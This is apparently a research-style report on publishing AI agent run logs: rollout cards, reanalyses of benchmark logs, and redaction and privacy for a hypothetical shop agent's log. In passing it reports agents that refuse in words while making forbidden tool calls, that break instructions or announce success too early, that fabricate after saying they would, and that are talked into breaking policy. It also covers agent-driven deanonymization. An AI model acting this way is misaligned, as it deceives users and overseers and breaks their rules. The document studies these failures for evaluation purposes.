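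The paper doesn't print how many problems each agent solved, but the two gaps are enough to work it out. With 500 problems each, 15.6 points is 78 problems. If SWE-agent solved *x*, Agentless solved *x* + 78, and the second gap gives

(x + 78)/496 − x/450 ≈ 0.133

Allowing for rounding, *x* must be between 116 and 120. With 116, the scores are:

| Missing submissions | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
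|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Left out | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

Leaving out missing submissions helps SWE-agent more because it has more of them. Whether that is fair depends on why they are missing. A user would call it a failure if the agent gave up or used up its budget, but it seems harsh to blame the agent for a server crash. The audit found that SWE-agent's software removes a problem from the submission file when certain runs end early, so the file can't show the reason, but a log of the run might.

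The second rule also compares the agents on different sets of problems. If the 50 that SWE-agent missed were unusually hard, it gets an easier test. A better comparison would use only the problems for which both agents submitted a fix. That requires results for each problem, not just totals.

Agentless is well ahead under either rule. The list of 37 discrepancies includes the full 15.6-point difference, but only 2.3 points come from the choice of rule, and the other 13.3 come from a difference between the agents.

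### Changing only the scoring rule

Masters and colleagues repeated this exercise on other benchmarks, keeping the saved outputs fixed and changing only how they turned them into a score.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Software that runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Software that runs the test or extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
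| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a model as grader | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Grading the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (data science competitions) | Beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 points |

The largest difference is on MLE-Bench, where 34.2% of submissions beat the median human competitor and 13.3% earned a gold medal. It is also the least surprising, since a gold medal is harder to earn. The choice of threshold misleads readers only if a paper reports a "pass rate" without defining a pass.

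The τ-bench result is more worrying because both rules seem like reasonable definitions of success. One checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and the other compares the agent's tool calls with an expected list. An agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route can pass the first check and fail the second. Switching rules reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone grading the pottery shop's refunds would face the same choice, since checking the payment ledger and checking the list of tool calls could lead to different grades.

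### New questions for four old releases

For one of the four older releases, the reanalysis produced a finding that was already known. GAP is a benchmark of requests that an agent should refuse, such as exporting patients' records. Masters and colleagues took the 4,855 responses that the benchmark had classified as safe based on their text and found that 1,002 of them (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent refused the request in its text.

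This was already the benchmark's headline result, though they present it as a new analysis. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) named the benchmark after this mismatch and reported it for each of six models under three kinds of system prompt. The rates in the paper add up to about 1,000 cases, but they vary widely, which a single pooled figure hides. A forbidden call accompanied 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals when the prompt encouraged tool use, and 1.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's when the prompt stressed safety. The tools were mock-ups and most of the requests tried to trick the agent, so the 20.6% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The reanalysis is still useful as a check, because outsiders got a matching count from the released file without running any models.

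In two other releases, longer runs seemed more likely to fail. In MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful one 11,586. In logs from COPRA, an agent that proves mathematical theorems, all 44 one-step attempts succeeded, but only 74 of the 864 longer ones did. Difficulty could explain both patterns, since agents take longer on hard problems and fail at them more often. COPRA's search presumably also stops as soon as it finds a proof, which would make short attempts almost always successful. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that neither result shows that extra work causes failure.

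The last release, from a method called Tree-of-Thought, supports a stronger conclusion because it contains logs of the same 20 crosswords solved in two ways. When the agent abandoned unpromising branches early, its average score rose from 0.32 to 0.44 and the average number of distinct actions fell from 49 to 29. Twenty puzzles is a small sample, but the puzzles' difficulty can't explain the difference.

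### What a rollout card contains

To make such work easier, Masters and colleagues propose that teams publish a rollout card, a bundle with four parts:

- The rollout record holds the task, the environment, the agent's actions, the files it produced, the timings and how the run ended, including any failure.
- A registry lists the reporting rule behind each published figure, with the version of the code that computes it.
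- Each figure has a drops manifest, which states what the calculation used and what it left out.
- The release terms describe any redactions, access limits and licences.

In the reference version, later entries can correct earlier ones but not overwrite them. Failures are recorded like any other entry, so a crashed run stays in the log.

Software can write part of the drops manifest. The scoring program reads the record through a tool that tracks which fields and rows it uses, and everything else in the record counts as dropped. The tool can't identify which losses would matter to a reader, so the researchers have to describe those themselves, for example by saying that the figure leaves out how long each action took.

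The manifest for the pottery shop's screen video covered a whole release. A manifest for the claim that the agent resolved 87% of complaints could look like this:

```
figure          87% of complaints resolved (40 of 46)
rule            count_complaints, version 1.0
fields read     complaint number, agent's replies, customer's later emails
rows left out   4 complaints that arrived while the email tool was down
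combined        all emails about one order count as one complaint
lost            time to first reply; size of refund
```

A reader who thinks the four lost emails should count can change the figure to 40 out of 50, or 80%, without asking the team for anything.

The study is good evidence that old records are worth keeping, but it barely tests rollout cards. Masters and colleagues converted the four releases into cards after their makers had published them, and nobody compared using the cards with using an ordinary dataset and a good description. Masters and colleagues also published 21 cards, but the ones for GAP, COPRA, MLE-Bench and the SWE-bench comparison hold labels or partial logs rather than full traces. They accept that a card can't stop a team from choosing a flattering metric, although it does make the choice easier to spot.

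### Larger studies of agent logs

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, combined 64,380 SWE-bench runs from 43 scaffolds. The logs had no common format, so they had to write 45 parsers. They left out submissions that the parsers couldn't read or that contained only the final fix. They then asked whether behaviours that predict success with one agent also predict it with others.

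Signals that go with success for one agent often don't for another. In one study of 126 combinations of scaffold and model, a lower error rate went with success in 47 and with failure in 48. One agent may produce errors because it is lost, while another runs tests early and learns from each failure. An even split could also arise by chance if error rate were unrelated to success in every combination, so the study uses a separate statistic to estimate how much of the variation exceeds sampling noise. Some signals were more stable. For example, successful runs were shorter in at least 88% of combinations.

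The strength of the link between a run's length in turns and its success still varied between combinations of scaffold and model. The scaffold explained 64% of that variation and the model 10%. A reader who finds many failed tool calls in the pottery shop's log therefore can't conclude that the agent was doing badly, or that the same pattern would mean the same with another scaffold. This is also a good reason to publish the scaffold's code.

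*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. About a quarter came from SWE-chat, and the rest were chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. A language model identified 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The most common complaint, in 38% of cases, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early.

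The study reports that 90.5% of these episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but caused no irreversible damage. The exact figure is uncertain, because the model's labels for the severity of damage matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time. The study also reports that 91.5% of visible resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. This is less alarming than it sounds, because only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, and an episode was counted only if a developer had objected, so the definition itself required some human correction. The count also leaves out developers who fixed the agent's code without objecting. Tang and colleagues couldn't compare models, because most of the saved histories didn't record which model had answered.

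Logs can also reveal faults in a test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in Sierra's τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. When they excluded those 25, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Much of that rise is arithmetic. The two averages imply a score on the discarded tasks of

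(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0)/25 = 1.6%

and removing half of a test that almost nobody passes will nearly double the score whatever the reason for the failures. The search also started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. So the result depends on whether those tasks really were faulty. It is credible because the team checked each one by hand and because another group had independently found many of the same problems.

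In the same logs, simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models scored about the same. That difference would matter to anyone choosing a model to handle a shop's refunds.

### Still no outside reanalysis of AI Village

A search in December 2026 found no published reanalysis of AI Village's logs by an outside team. AI Digest asks everyone who gets access to report their publications, and its dataset page listed none in July 2026. The same page showed 1,448 downloads in a month, so there seems to be interest. Binksmith announced the release when the project had been running for over a year, so researchers have had the data for about eight months at most, and some studies may be under way.

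*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, by the project's own team at AI Digest, shows what an outside reanalysis could look like. The team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. The search finds only fabrications that an agent announces in its reasoning, so the true number could be much higher.

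Pilditch and colleagues have come closest to an outside reanalysis of a field experiment. They analysed a run from the same project as the six-day study of unpublished papers, and found that the agent was busy with operational work and writing up but made little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. This fits the original team's complaint that an agent settled on a method too early.

The log of this run also contains 57 messages from the operator, while the six-day study lists three human interventions. The two papers may describe different runs, and many of the messages may have been routine or automatic, but a reader would want to see the messages before accepting the count of three.

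This reanalysis is only partly independent, because one of its four authors also worked with Kirgis and Kapoor on the log analysis paper. Most outsiders probably couldn't repeat it, because the run was about the research question on tables of data, and the project had withheld the detailed logs for that question as of August.

Several outside teams have studied Moltbook, the social network for agents. For example, *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) draws on a public release of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. That release doesn't include the agents' prompts, so it isn't a full record of their runs. According to Redwood Research, outsiders also read over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but these came from an incident rather than an experiment, and OpenAI shared them privately.

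### Does this justify releasing field logs?

Most of the evidence for releasing logs comes from benchmarks and coding. Many of the public datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues likewise collect failed runs or software engineering work. This matters because a benchmark offers thousands of comparable runs, while the pottery shop offers a single month-long run, which is too little data to repeat the comparison of 126 combinations.

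Checks on individual events carry over much better. An outsider can compare the agent's words with its tool calls, as in GAP, or recount the 50 complaints under another rule. The developer sessions also show that logs of real people at work can support a large study. Still, the objection stands for now, because no fully independent team appears to have published a major finding from a field experiment's full run record. The main reason to release one is that nobody can check the original team's account without it.

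A second worry is that people who search a large log for long enough will find patterns that are only chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated ideas about what makes the shop's agent grant a refund, such as the length of the email or the time of day. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Pilditch and colleagues warn that language models make this easier, because a researcher can keep changing the question, the model or the unit of text until a pattern appears. Models also produce false matches. In the study of developer sessions, a second check rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 episodes that the first search had found.

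If someone finds an email in which the agent promised a refund that never arrived, the email is real however long they searched. But a long search can also turn up patterns by chance, so a claim that the agent refuses refunds more often at night needs more safeguards. The researcher can write down the question and the counting rule before opening the log, or explore the first 15 days and test the idea on the last 15. That split is imperfect for an agent with memory, because what happened on day 10 can still affect day 20. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a model's labels against human ones on logs that nobody used to write the labelling instructions. Publishing the ideas that failed would also help.

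The original team can search for patterns as freely as outsiders can, and if it keeps the log private, nobody else can see how many ideas it tried. Everyone who analyses the log should use careful methods to avoid finding false patterns, but the risk of finding them is a poor reason to withhold the log.

A log can't show what would have happened under different conditions, and this limitation is the hardest to get around. If the shop's agent gave suppliers better answers after J. widened its email search on day 9, the change may have helped, or the suppliers may have asked easier questions. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. The crossword logs met that standard because someone had run both versions. Ma and colleagues came closer than most by comparing the same model in six to eight scaffolds, but developers had chosen which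 combinations of model and scaffold to submit.

While the model is still available, outsiders can sometimes run a small experiment. They could take the saved request from day 19, in which the agent's memory included a false note that all glazes were dishwasher safe, correct that note, and send both versions to the model a hundred times each. If the bad advice appeared only with the original version, the false note would be the likely cause. The experiment still couldn't show what the customer would have done with a correct answer.

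## Protecting other people who appear in the logs

The saved request from day 19 also contains the customer's name and email address. She asked whether her bowl could go in the dishwasher, and she never agreed to appear in a dataset. The pottery shop's log contains information about 400 outside people, and the team has to decide what to remove before publishing it. Almost everything it removes is evidence that someone might need.

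### Who appears, and where

| Person | Where they appear | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Emails, order lookups, refund calls, the payment ledger | Names in file names and web addresses |
| Supplier or other correspondent | Emails, invoices, delivery records | People further down in a quoted email thread |
| Someone a customer mentions | Gift addresses, family stories | They may not know that the shop exists |
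| Bystander in a screenshot | Inbox previews, product reviews, profile photos | Text too small for software to read but not for a person |
| Anyone in the agent's memory | Notes, summaries and later requests | Nicknames and descriptions that the agent made up |

The long-term memory file spreads names through the logs more than anything else does. If the background process copies a customer's name into it on day 9, about 4,200 later requests will include her name, even if she never writes again.

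Screenshots capture information about people who have nothing to do with the agent's work. *CAPED* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, calls this "incidental visual privacy exposure." When the shop's agent opens its inbox to find one email, the screenshot may also show the senders and first lines of 20 others.

### Public activity and consent

Some people in a log acted in public, for example by reviewing a bowl on a marketplace or commenting on a GitHub project. Richards and colleagues make a good case for collecting such activity without asking permission, as they did for AgentLogs. GitHub's policies explicitly allow any method of obtaining publicly available data, and the only details the team kept about each user were the login, GitHub ID and account creation date.

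Asking for consent could also bias the shop's log towards successes. The agent resolved 40 of the shop's 50 complaints. If five of the ten customers whose complaints it didn't resolve refused to appear in the dataset and everyone else agreed, the published log would show 40 of 45 complaints resolved, or 89% instead of 80%.

Someone who posts a review expects shoppers on that page to read it, but a dataset can put the review next to everything else she wrote under the same login, make it all searchable and keep it after she deletes the original. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, points out that people are often unaware of web scraping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when scraping collects personal data, even from public pages.

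The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), sensitive information, such as health or political opinions, counts as public only if the person actively chose to publish it. A photo posted by a friend doesn't qualify. In one example, a psychology institute may study health information from public social media profiles without consent. The institute replaces the names, tells the users through the platform and lets them object.

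Collecting public activity without consent can therefore be lawful and reasonable, if people learn about it and can opt out. That reasoning doesn't apply well to the pottery shop, because its customers wrote private emails.

### Identifying people without their names

In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia, who had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname. Around the same time, two researchers showed that they could match anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person.

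Such attacks used to require either structured data or hours of skilled work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can now do this work on ordinary text. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them (67%), but named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to find than most.

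Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with identifying details partly removed. Several teams have tested whether the interviewees could still be identified. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports identifying 6 of the 24 scientists who had mentioned a publication. In several cases, no single answer identified the person, but follow-up questions drew out details that together matched one paper. Details spread across a month of emails with a supplier could identify someone in the same way.

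*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counted 53, including cases where the search only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as a paper's authors. Neither figure is certain, because only Anthropic could know who the interviewees were. At 3.4%, about 14 of the shop's 400 people would be identifiable. Most customers reveal less in an email than in an interview about their work, but the shop's log may also contain their town and what they bought.

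To test attacks against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 invented interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best model configurations each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without searching the web. Anyone can run these models privately, so the shop can't count on model providers to block such attacks. The percentages would be lower for ordinary customers, who don't usually promote themselves online.

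Removing names helped only a little. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had identified the interviewee, then masked the names, places and similar items with Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft. At least one attacker still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of them. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left clues such as a job combined with a project and its dates. According to Wen and Li, several large public datasets, including SWE-chat, use this kind of masking.

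Weak redaction can also harm people who were never in the log. In some tests, a model found the right name in its search results but gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, it named someone who had nothing to do with the interview.

### What data protection law and ethics review ask

The GDPR applies to a shop that offers goods to people in the EU, even if the team works elsewhere. The GDPR's research rules are more flexible than its ordinary ones, but only for genuine research with proper safeguards, as the EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026) explains.

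The EDPB lists six signs of genuine research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. A project that meets all six can presume that it qualifies as research. A retailer's analysis of its sales to improve its marketing doesn't qualify. An AI company that runs a shop partly for publicity may be a borderline case. A written research plan and an outside ethics review would strengthen its claim. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up teams up with a university and uses the university's ethics board.

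Qualifying as research lets a team keep data for longer and reuse it for later studies. It can also weigh in the team's favour if the team relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. But it doesn't give a team permission to publish names. The EDPB considers publishing directly identifiable data appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the person's consent. Otherwise researchers should use anonymous data, or pseudonyms if that isn't possible.

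Whether a log is anonymous depends partly on who holds it. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accept that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that this follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, and that the test is what each holder can realistically do with the data. If the shop keeps a list that links "Customer 212" to a real name, the log is still personal data for the shop, but a researcher who receives the log without the list might hold anonymous data. A public release is a harder case because anyone with a few dollars could have an AI agent search the web for clues to who the customers are.

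Both sets of guidelines came out as drafts, so the final wording may differ. The consultation on the research guidelines ended on 25 June 2026 (Inside Privacy, *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research*, 2026), and the one on the anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

Ethics reviewers consider whether the study could harm people or treat them unfairly, which is a broader question than whether it complies with data protection law. The EDPB's summary of ethical standards includes respect for people's autonomy, consent to take part, transparency and oversight. According to the summary, informed consent has long been a rule in medicine and is now common in other fields. Consent to take part in a study is separate from consent as a legal basis for using someone's data, so a team may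 need one without the other.

Review boards exempted both Wen and Li's study and the related one on anonymization, but a team's own board may not exempt a shop. Those studies used existing or invented texts, whereas the shop's agent takes money from people and can give them bad advice.

### Collecting less and telling people

Personal data is safest when the agent never receives it. The order tool can return the item, price and delivery status without the customer's address or phone number, and the team can turn off notifications and inbox previews. For phones, *CAPED* similarly proposes showing the model only what the task requires. The team should remove this data before it reaches the agent, because if the agent sees an address that the log leaves out, readers no longer know everything the agent saw.

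Such limits change the experiment, so the team should describe them as part of the scaffold. For example, an agent that can't see customers' addresses can't notice that three customers who want refunds live in the same flat.

Customers also need to know what is happening. A notice on the order page and at the bottom of each email could read:

```
An AI agent runs this shop as a research experiment. We record all
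messages and plan to publish them in March, without names and with
other identifying details removed. To see what we hold about you, or
to ask us to leave you out, write to privacy@...
```

Some customers who read the notice will test the agent, as Anthropic's staff did in Project Vend, instead of buying a bowl, and others will go elsewhere. A team might therefore prefer to tell nobody until the month is over. The EDPB accepts covert research only when telling people would make the study impossible or seriously impair it, and it expects safeguards such as ethics review. It discusses this exception under the rules for data that a team did not collect directly from the person. The exception might cover a customer's sister who receives a gift, but probably not the customers, because they write to the shop themselves.

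A team is also exempt from contacting people individually if it got their data from someone else and reaching them would take disproportionate effort. This exemption is hard to justify for people whose email addresses are in the log. If a stranger's name appears in a screenshot, blurring it makes more sense than trying to find out who they are.

A customer might mention her arthritis in an email asking for a lighter teapot. This is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data, so the team would need her explicit consent or another specific legal ground to keep it. Deleting the mention of arthritis is simpler, but readers would then not know why the agent recommended the lightest teapot in the shop.

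### Finding the names

Suppose each of the 400 people appears ten times in the shop's stored text, which makes 4,000 mentions, and the software detects 99% of them. About 40 mentions survive. If the misses are independent, the chance that the software catches all ten mentions of a given person is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The expected number of people with at least one surviving mention is

400 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 38

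So a 1% miss rate leaves nearly 10% of the people exposed. At 99.9% detection, about four people would remain exposed.

Misses are rarely independent, because software that doesn't recognise an unusual name may miss it every time. In the extreme case, the 40 surviving mentions would all refer to the same four people, ten mentions each. Fewer people would be exposed than if the misses were independent, but a reader could follow each of them through the whole month.

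A second pass can fix most of the independent misses. The team takes every name the software found at least once, adds the names and addresses from the order records, and searches the whole log for them. This also catches unusual names that the software never recognised, if they are in the order records. It doesn't catch misspellings, nicknames or descriptions such as "my neighbour who runs the post office".

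Software that detects and masks names can also remove information that researchers need. In a pottery shop's log, software that mistakes "Clay" for a first name would mask the most common material. A person should review the list of masked words, which is much shorter than the log, to catch such mistakes.

Personal data is harder to remove from images than from text. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) presents a set of 44,865 artificial screenshots of online shops with the personal data marked, including half-completed forms and order details that could help identify a buyer. A model trained on them scored 0.753 out of 1 on a standard measure of how accurately software finds and outlines items in a picture, compared with 0.357 for a method based on extracting the text. The model still makes too many errors for a team to publish 6,000 screenshots without a person looking at them. The team could black out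 everything except the part of the screen the agent used, but readers could then no longer tell whether the agent had overlooked a warning elsewhere on the page.

### Replacing them

Here is how three methods would treat an email to the shop:

```
original      "Maria Lind here. I won the county bread prize in May. The
              bowl I ordered for my rye dough arrived cracked."

name masked   "[NAME] here. I won the county bread prize in May. The
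              bowl I ordered for my rye dough arrived cracked."

pseudonym     "Customer 212 here. I won the county bread prize in May.
              The bowl I ordered for my rye dough arrived cracked."

rewritten     "Customer 212 here. I bake a lot. The bowl I ordered for
              my dough arrived cracked."
```

With plain masks, readers can't tell that the person who complained on day 12 is the one who asked about her refund on day 15. Consistent pseudonyms preserve that link and are usually the better choice. But they also let a stranger combine everything Customer 212 wrote, which is how the reporters found the AOL user. A new pseudonym for each conversation would be safer, but the two emails about the refund would then seem to come from two different people.

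Replacing a name also removes any information the name conveyed. Nobody could then use the log to study whether the agent was more generous to customers with certain kinds of names. The team could run that analysis before redaction and publish the totals.

Anyone can still identify her from the first two replacements by looking up the winner of the bread prize. Only the rewritten version deals with this. Li, Wen and Li tested several methods on the 53 interviews they had found to be identifiable, using three models as attackers. They also measured how much information survived by counting the links a reader could still recover between facts about the interviewee and things the interviewee said.

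| Method | Interviews still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model to anonymize the text | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues, 2025) | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, Li, Wen and Li's own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, weakest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

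AURA first has a model with web search look for details that could identify this person. It then masks them and has a model fill the gaps with vaguer ones. The random word replacement uses differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee, but the strongest setting left nothing useful. AURA gives no such guarantee, and a future model may succeed where these three failed.

AURA loses more of the facts about interviewees' backgrounds than about their views and experiences. One version kept 75.3% of the first kind and 95.1% of the second. That loss would be acceptable for many questions about the shop, such as whether the agent kept its promises.

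Rewriting details to protect someone's identity is riskier in a log than in an interview, because later steps refer back to earlier ones. For example, a customer might mention winning a prize in an email asking for a refund, and the agent might reply "Congratulations on the prize!" If the team rewrites only the email, the agent will seem to have invented the prize. If the team also rewrites the reply, readers can't examine whether the prize helped the customer get the refund. The log should mark every rewritten passage so that readers don't mistake the team's words for the customer's or the agent's.

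For the same reason, the shop shouldn't replace true details with false ones, such as a different prize in a different county. When Wen and Li tried this, the attackers' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, while masking names lowered it to 62.0%. But some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still found the person, and a log with invented details is poor evidence of what happened.

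### Checking the result

After redaction, someone who didn't do the redacting should read a random sample of the log. Suppose they read 300 of the 6,000 steps and find no leaks. If a share *p* of all steps contained a leak, the chance of a clean sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the log could still have leaks in up to about 60 steps.

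If the 40 surviving mentions are in 40 different steps, the sample would include two of them on average, but it would miss them all about 13% of the time. Lowering the limit from 60 steps to six would mean reading about 2,400 steps. So a clean sample is a reason to publish only if the team would accept a few dozen leaks. AI Digest sensibly describes its removal of passwords from the AI Village data as a best effort and asks readers to report any that remain.

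The team learns more from finding one leak than from a clean sample. If the reader finds a customer's surname in the filename of an attached photo, the team should check every attachment and then draw a new sample. The team should sample screenshots separately, because their error rate is probably higher.

The team can also try to identify the people in its own log before anyone else does. At Lermen and colleagues' cost of $1 to $4 per profile, testing all 400 people would cost $400 to $1,600. The test involves personal data, so the team should include it in its ethics application and keep the results private. Telling the model to protect privacy would make the test unreliable. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, the models often withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases they had already retrieved it.

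### Handling removal requests

Under the GDPR, people can ask researchers to delete their data. The researchers may refuse if deletion would probably make the study impossible or seriously impair it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants them to use this exception rarely and to consider each request individually. Deleting one person's data usually does little damage to a large study, but it might do more if that person is one of a few central people.

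In one of its examples, a software developer who has changed his first name asks a research institute to delete an entry containing his old name. The institute refuses because it studies who wrote the software at each point in time. The pottery shop would have a much weaker case for keeping a customer's name, since "Customer 212" would work just as well for its purpose.

People can also object to the use of their data, and their circumstances matter. The EDPB's examples are someone with a rare disease, who may be identifiable even under a pseudonym, and a relative of one of the researchers. If the shop's only customer in a small village asks to be left out, the team should probably remove her emails altogether.

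The best time for requests is before publication, because the team can't recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. The shop could write to everyone whose address it has and wait 30 days. It also needs to keep the list that links names to pseudonyms so that it can find Maria Lind's messages when she writes. That list should be stored separately, with restricted access. After publication, the team can still issue a new version and ask people to delete the old one.

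Removals also change the results. If one unhappy customer withdraws, the next researcher will count 49 complaints where the team reported 50. The drops manifest can explain the difference without describing her:

```
left out       all messages from one customer
reason         removal request, received after version 1.0
effect         1 complaint fewer, unresolved
what remains   the complaint still counts in the published totals
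```

### What three other teams chose

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published 4,265 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. They replaced identifiers with consistent pseudonyms and removed all user messages and all text going into or out of tools, leaving mostly character counts, token counts and timings. This was enough for their purpose of helping engineers run models more efficiently. For example, they found that tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the total time spent on tools.

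The same treatment would make the pottery shop's log useless for checking the team's story. A reader would see that the refund call took 31 seconds and how many characters it returned, but not that the payment company had held the money. Even this data isn't completely anonymous, since a colleague might recognise a developer by the hours they worked.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) relied on users' consent. The researchers sampled 20,000 records of people using coding agents and turned 129 of the requests into test tasks. The users had agreed in writing to research use, on condition that the researchers protected their privacy, and the team removed sensitive details before using the data. The team published its scoring rules, summaries of the data and a few selected prompts, but not the full logs. Outsiders can therefore study the method but can't check whether the 129 tasks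 represent the full sample. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people, such as a client whose name appears in the user's files.

For *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026), Li, Jia and colleagues recorded the work of 1,246 paid volunteers for three days, including everything they typed, copied and viewed in their code editors. The recordings may contain private code belonging to the volunteers' employers, and the consent agreement doesn't permit unrestricted release. Approved researchers can instead submit a model or agent to a test platform for the study's benchmark, ProCodeBench, and receive its results without seeing the data.

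A test platform that keeps the data private protects people well and still lets outsiders compare models. The shop could offer one for its saved refund requests, so researchers could test how often another model would grant a refund. But a platform supports only the tests its makers thought of. The ProCodeBench paper describes a test set of 774 samples, while its main results cover 759. There may be a simple reason for the missing 15, but outsiders can't look at the data to find it.

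## Deciding what to withhold and who gets access

Parts of a log may need to be held back for reasons besides customers' privacy. A supplier may have offered the pottery shop a confidential discount on clay, a screenshot of a settings page may show a password, and the company behind the model may not want the model's reasoning published.

### Reasoning that competitors could train on

Developers can train a model on the output of a stronger one. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate work as well as the answer. *AgentHER* showed that old logs have some value as training data. A company therefore has a good reason to protect its models' raw reasoning, especially that of unreleased models, which competitors can't otherwise get.

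This reason is much weaker for the shop. Its log contains only summaries of the reasoning, which Anthropic already shows to paying customers. A competitor could pay to use the same model and produce far more than 6,000 summaries on tasks it chose. If the team withheld the summaries, readers would lose more than Anthropic would gain, because the summaries are often the best clue to why the agent did something.

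The team still has to check its model provider's terms. Large providers have long barred customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. Such a clause doesn't forbid publication, but it can conflict with a dataset's licence. Richards and colleagues released AgentLogs under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose if they give credit. If the team did the same, it might be giving others a permission it doesn't have. AI Digest's ban on training without written consent avoids this problem. Providers change their terms, so the team should save a copy of those in force during the run and ask the provider in writing if anything is unclear.

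### Private prompts and scaffolds

A company that sells agents may consider its prompts and scaffold a large part of its product. Prompts can also contain rules that strangers could exploit. If the shop's prompt allows refunds under $50 without a photo, publishing it on day 10 would invite false damage claims for bowls that cost just under $50.

The risk of false claims ends when the shop closes. The prompt's commercial value may last longer, but a team that keeps its prompt secret should also limit its claims about the model, because readers can't tell how much of the agent's behaviour came from its instructions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that a better scaffold could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

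A team with a valuable prompt could publish a description and a dated changelog of it, and show the full text only to approved researchers. It could also publish a salted hash of the prompt on day 1, then the prompt and salt a year later. Anyone could then confirm that the team hadn't rewritten the prompt in between.

### Suppliers' prices

Suppose the clay supplier gave the shop a 20% discount on condition that the shop keep it secret. If the price appears in a public log, the supplier's other customers will ask for the same discount, and the next supplier may refuse to deal with an experiment. The promise was reasonable, but if the log omits the prices, nobody can check whether the agent bought well or the shop made money.

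One compromise is to multiply every supplier's prices by the same secret number. If the agent paid $0.90 per kilogram when another supplier offered $0.72, multiplying both by 1.37 gives $1.23 and $0.99. Readers can still see that the agent paid about 25% too much.

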